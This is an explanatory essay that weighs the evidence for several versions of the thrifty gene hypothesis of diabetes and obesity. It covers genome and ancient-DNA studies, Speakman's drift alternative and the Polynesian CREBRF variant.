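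A poor score shows that the supporter can't use the theory to tell real findings from invented ones, and so should not be impressed by how well it explains the real ones. It doesn't show that the theory is false.

### What exactly is the thrifty gene hypothesis?

Diabetes is harmful and runs in families, so it is puzzling that natural selection has not made the genes behind it rare. In a 1962 paper, the American geneticist James Neel suggested that these genes once helped people survive when food was short. Other publications had cited the paper 2,646 times by the end of 2023, according to *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* (Brassington, Arner and colleagues, 2024).

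Neel's original claim was quite specific. As he recalled in *The "Thrifty Genotype" in 1998* (Neel, 1999), he thought people prone to diabetes had a "quick insulin trigger". Insulin moves sugar out of the blood, so a quick release after a meal would have reduced the sugar lost in urine. He thought that when food was always available, the high insulin levels would provoke substances that oppose insulin, and these would cause diabetes.

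Since then, the name has covered several claims. *The PPARGC1A Is the Gene Responsible for Thrifty Metabolism Related Metabolic Diseases* distinguishes an early version from a late one. In the early version, selection favoured the risk variants for most of human evolution, so they should be old and most populations should have them. In the late version, the variants became useful only more recently. *The role of climate and out-of-Africa migration* says they became useful when people left Africa, while other writers say it was when farming began. A third version applies only to Polynesians, whose ancestors crossed long stretches of ocean with limited food.

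The difference matters when someone tests the hypothesis. *Can Evidence from Genome-Wide Association Studies and Positive Natural Selection Surveys Be Used to Evaluate the Thrifty Gene Hypothesis in East Asians?* identified three diabetes risk variants that selection seemed to have favoured. All three were ancestral, meaning the original form of the gene rather than a recent mutation, and the paper counted this against the hypothesis. But it is evidence against only the late version, because the early version predicts that the variants would be ancestral.

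### Are the facts right?

The main fact is well established. Type 2 diabetes, the most common form, is widespread in industrial societies and rare among people who live by hunting, gathering or small-scale farming. Geneticists have also found many variants that raise the risk.

A second supposed fact is less secure. *Has Human Evolution Stopped?* reports that, on modern diets, diabetes is more common in populations with a recent history of famine, such as the Pima of Arizona. But Neel describes a comparison with the Pima of northern Mexico, whose ancestors separated from those of the Arizona Pima an estimated 700 to 1,000 years ago, and concludes from it that the high rate of diabetes on reservations must be mainly due to changes in lifestyle.

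This comparison is good evidence that lifestyle matters, but it can't test the thrifty gene hypothesis. If both groups carry thrifty genes, only the group with plentiful food and little exercise should develop much diabetes. The same would happen if neither group had any unusual genes. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare people of different ancestry who live the same way.

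The hypothesis also assumes that famine was common. Brassington and colleagues report that comparisons of hunter-gatherer societies have not supported this. Hunter-gatherers can move, switch foods and share what they find. Sharing especially weakens the hypothesis because it makes a person's survival depend less on their own fat.

### Speakman's objections and his rival explanation

The biologist John Speakman is the best-known critic of the hypothesis. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* describes a common objection that infections and diarrhoea cause many of the deaths in a famine, so genes for resisting disease may matter more than genes for storing fat. *The sedentary (r)evolution* recounts Speakman's argument that if being fat had been so useful, few people should still be lean.

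A short calculation shows the force of this argument. If each copy of a variant gives an advantage of $s$, the odds of finding the variant grow by a factor of $1+s$ per generation. Starting from a frequency $p_0$, the frequency $p_t$ after $t$ generations is given by:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

A variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 920 generations, or about 26,000 years, to rise from 1 per cent of copies to 99 per cent. That is a small part of human history. If famine had favoured thrifty variants this strongly for most of that history, nearly everyone would now carry them.

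Neel had a possible answer to this. He thought an insulin trigger that was too quick might be as harmful as one that was too slow, in which case selection would have kept both fast and slow versions in the population. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis much less informative, because such a balance could explain almost any frequency of either version. The advantage of each variant may also have been far smaller than 1 per cent. Speakman's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that famine strongly and constantly favoured fatness.

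Speakman's rival explanation is genetic drift. As *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* describes it, predators once made it dangerous to be fat and slow. When people began to cooperate and use fire, the danger fell, and selection stopped removing variants that promote fat storage. Those variants then became more or less common by chance, which would explain why some people gain weight easily and others don't.

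Hales and Barker proposed another rival in 1992, the *thrifty phenotype* hypothesis. They suggested that a fetus short of food develops in ways that help it survive early on but make diabetes more likely later. The risk would then depend on conditions before birth and would not require special genes.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Variants that raise the risk | People at highest risk today |
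|---|---|---|
| Famine favoured thrifty genes | Selection favoured them more often than similar variants elsewhere in the genome | Carriers with plentiful food |
| The variants drifted | Selection favoured them no more often than similar variants elsewhere | Carriers with plentiful food |
| Undernourishment before birth changed the body | No particular pattern | People with low birth weights |

Brassington and colleagues cite a review that found a link between low birth weight and later metabolic disease in about 30 populations. This supports the thrifty phenotype hypothesis but doesn't rule out the others, because a person can have both a low birth weight and genes that raise the risk of disease. To tell whether famine or genetic drift made those genes common, researchers have to look at the genome.

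### What genomes show

Selection can leave traces in DNA. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries with it a long stretch of neighbouring DNA that takes generations to break up. A supporter could have said in advance that the hypothesis would fail if such traces were no more common around risk variants than elsewhere.

By that standard, the general hypothesis has mostly failed. In 2009 Southam and colleagues checked the 30 or so variants then known to affect diabetes or obesity and found no general sign of selection. Wang and Speakman later examined 115 variants linked to obesity, with the same result. Speakman's group also looked at nine obesity-related variants that did show signs of selection. Selection had favoured the fatter version in four cases and the leaner version in five, about what chance would give.

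These tests may miss selection that acted long ago, because its traces fade over time, and selection that changed many variants by amounts too small to detect. The results therefore count less against the early version than against the late one. But a defender who relies on fading traces is only explaining why there is no genetic evidence for the hypothesis.

One positive result shows why it matters to consider a rival explanation. *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* says that a 2020 study in *Cell* proved for the first time that a thrifty gene exists, in a region of chromosome 2 called 2q21.3. The same region contains the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Selection strongly favoured variants that let adults drink milk, and these could have carried the supposed thrifty gene with them. Selection for either the thrifty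 gene or the milk-drinking variants would produce the long stretch of shared DNA seen there.

### A result that people read both ways

Ancient DNA lets researchers track changes in the frequency of genetic variants directly instead of inferring them from living people. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (2024), Akbari, Barton and colleagues used DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 14,000 years. They combined the variants that predict body fat today into a single score. The average score fell by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years, which is a large change.

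They called the fall "consistent with" the thrifty gene hypothesis, reasoning that storing energy became a disadvantage after farming began. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *Recent human evolution in Europe*, agrees that it fits the idea that farmers had less need to store fat. But PsyPost's *Ancient DNA maps how natural selection shaped European traits over 10,000 years* reports the same fall as a challenge to the hypothesis.

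If the score had risen, supporters could have said that farmers needed more fat than hunter-gatherers because they depended on a few crops and starved when the harvest failed. Some researchers have in fact argued that selection for thrifty genes was more likely after farming began. A hypothesis with no claim about when famine was worst can therefore explain either result, so neither result supports it.

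The result becomes useful once the claim includes a date. If farming made famine worse and so favoured fatness, the score should have risen in Europe and the Near East. It fell, which is substantial evidence against that form of the late version. The early version yields no prediction about farmers unless we also assume something about how secure their food was.

The final paper, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), used DNA from 15,836 ancient people and again found a fall. Its abstract no longer mentions the thrifty gene hypothesis. It says that the variants' effects were measured in industrialised societies, and that it is unclear how they relate to what was useful in the past. A variant that makes office workers fat today may have had a different effect on Bronze Age farmers.

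### The Samoan variant

The strongest candidate for a thrifty gene is a variant of the gene CREBRF, which researchers studying Samoans reported in 2016. About 46 per cent of Samoans carry at least one copy, while hardly anyone outside the Pacific does. Each copy raises body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) by about 1.4, according to *A murine model of the human CREBRFR457Q obesity-risk variant* (Kanshana, Mattila and colleagues, 2021). The best-known obesity variant elsewhere raises it by only 0.37.

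*Polygenic and single-locus selection on BMI during Polynesian expansion* (Miwa, Isshiki and colleagues, 2025) also found signs of selection on the variant in 22 Tongans, as earlier studies had in Samoans. It estimates that the variant began to spread about 100 generations ago, or 2,800 years, around the time people settled Tonga. This match is real evidence for the Polynesian version, because the estimate could easily have given a different date.

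Selection alone may not explain how common the variant is. Miwa and colleagues estimated an advantage of 1.3 per cent. If this applies to each copy, 100 generations of selection would multiply the ratio of variant to other copies by $1.013^{100}$, or about 3.6. The variant now makes up about 26 per cent of copies in Samoa, so with the same advantage there it would have had to start at about 9 per cent, whereas a new mutation starts as a single copy. Either the estimate is too low or the variant also became more common by chance, which is quite possible if only a few canoes of settlers founded the population.

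The larger problem is that the variant seems to protect people from diabetes. Kanshana and colleagues report that, among people of the same body mass index, each copy reduces the odds of diabetes by about 40 per cent. Dinh, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Meta-analysis of over 8,000 individuals from Hawai‘i and Samoa for genetic associations* (2026) that people with the variant tend to be heavier but have less diabetes, and linked it to lower fasting blood sugar. Neel wanted to explain why genes for diabetes are common, and a gene that reduces diabetes can't help explain that, even if it was useful at sea.

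It may not be a gene for storing fat either. Miwa and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the extra weight is mainly lean tissue such as muscle. *The impact of CREBRF rs373863828 Pacific-variant on infant body composition* found that infants of Polynesian ancestry with the variant had about 0.4 kilograms less fat at 12 to 18 months than those without it, although their body mass index was similar. Miwa and colleagues mention that the variant may have spread because muscle helped people to paddle, or because it kept them warm on cold nights at sea.

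Laboratory results are mixed. Mouse fat cells with the human variant stored more fat, and extra CREBRF protected such cells from starvation. But when Kanshana and colleagues gave live mice the equivalent variant, it made no difference to their weight, fat or blood sugar on a rich diet, and it made no clear difference to how they coped with fasting. *Limited Metabolic Effect of the CREBRFR457Q Obesity Variant in Mice* also reports little effect. Mice may respond differently from people, so the best test would be to measure how much energy people with and without the variant use during a short fast.

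If voyages selected for thrift, other Polynesian variants might show it too. An earlier candidate, in the gene PPARGC1A, was unusually common in Polynesians. *Testing the thrifty gene hypothesis* linked it to body mass index in Tongans but not in Maori. *Lack of direct evidence for natural selection* (Cadzow, Merriman and colleagues, 2016) found no direct evidence that selection had favoured it. Dinh and colleagues searched the genomes of up to 8,461 Native Hawaiians and Samoans and found no other common Polynesian variant with a comparable effect on weight or diabetes, but they add that current methods may miss variants that are rare elsewhere.

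Miwa and colleagues tried to detect many small changes at once. Their score for body mass index rose between about 100 and 50 generations ago and then fell. They attribute the rise to scarce food during the settlement of the Pacific, and suggest that the fall may reflect changes after contact with Europeans. But 50 generations is 1,400 years, and Europeans first reached Tonga in 1616, some 1,000 years after the fall began, so contact can't explain why it began. The score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 22 people and uses effects measured in East Asians.

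### Did the repairs predict anything new?

Neel's original mechanism failed early. Other laboratories could not confirm that the substances opposing insulin existed, except in rare cases, and Neel accepted that the physiological basis of his hypothesis had "collapsed". He kept the general idea and in 1998 extended it from diabetes to obesity and high blood pressure, arguing that all three come from old, well-tested genes that modern life overwhelms.

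This revision covers more diseases but predicts less about each one. Neel no longer said which process had been thrifty, and he declined to speculate about the genes. He already knew that all three diseases were rare in traditional societies, so that fact could not test the new version. His statement that the concept was "as viable as when first advanced" is hard to accept, because the first version made a claim that laboratories could check.

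Brassington and colleagues describe a better successor, the *evolutionary mismatch* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, traits suited to past environments can cause disease in new ones, whether or not famine was involved. It is broader still, but when researchers apply it to particular genes, it yields a new prediction that variants that cause disease in industrial societies should be harmless or helpful in people who live more as our ancestors did.

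One promising example is the variant APOE4, which raises the risk of heart disease in industrial societies. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, it seems to reduce inflammation without raising that risk. But this benefit probably has more to do with infection than with famine, so it supports mismatch rather than thrift. Brassington and colleagues say that nobody has yet made such comparisons systematically across the genome. They are studying the Orang Asli of Malaysia, some of whom are moving to a more industrial way of life.

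The versions therefore deserve different verdicts:

| Version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A quick insulin trigger leads to diabetes by provoking substances that oppose insulin | Refuted, as far as such a claim can be |
| Famine favoured risk variants for most of human evolution | Unsupported: famine seems to have been less common than Neel assumed, and most genome studies found no general pattern |
| Famine favoured risk variants after farming began | Probably false in Europe and the Near East, and unsupported elsewhere |
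| Ocean voyages favoured a thrifty variant in Polynesians | Selection on CREBRF is likely, but the reason is unknown and the variant doesn't explain diabetes |
| Old genes cause disease in new environments | Probably true of some genes, but researchers have tested few of them |

### When the accusation is wrong

The label "just-so story" no longer fits the thrifty gene hypothesis, because researchers have tested it for decades and critics can point to the results. It is more damaging to say that most genome studies found no sign of it, and supporters can then see what they would have to find. The label is even less suitable for an explanation that has passed its tests, such as the one linking zebras' stripes to flies.

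The accusation would have been unfair in 1962 too, for a different reason. Neel offered a conjecture about how diabetes genes could have become common, and the full title of *Diabetes mellitus* (1962) ends with a question mark. A conjecture needs only to be possible and worth testing. Anyone who repeated it as an established fact was at fault. Repeating it that way could do harm, because a genetic explanation can draw attention away from other causes of disease among Indigenous peoples. Brassington and colleagues mention colonisation, poverty and unequal access to health care.

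Critics also use the accusation to protect their own explanations. Gottlieb, for example, did not apply it to his own idea that women lost the swellings of fertile chimpanzees because humans walk upright, and Kurzban was right to object. If women did have swellings, walking upright could easily explain that too, by making the swellings visible from further away. Kurzban also recalls a critic who proposed a test for separating stories from hypotheses, but whose own explanation failed it.

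Explanations that leave out selection need to pass the same test. Drift can make a variant common or rare, so a variant's frequency alone is no better evidence for drift than for famine. Genome studies have failed to find selection for fatness, which favours Speakman's explanation over Neel's but doesn't show whether predators once kept people thin. Brassington and colleagues consider that question largely uninvestigated. Biologists could study animals on islands that have had no predators for many generations. If Speakman is right, those animals should vary more in fatness than their relatives on the mainland, even where food is equally plentiful.
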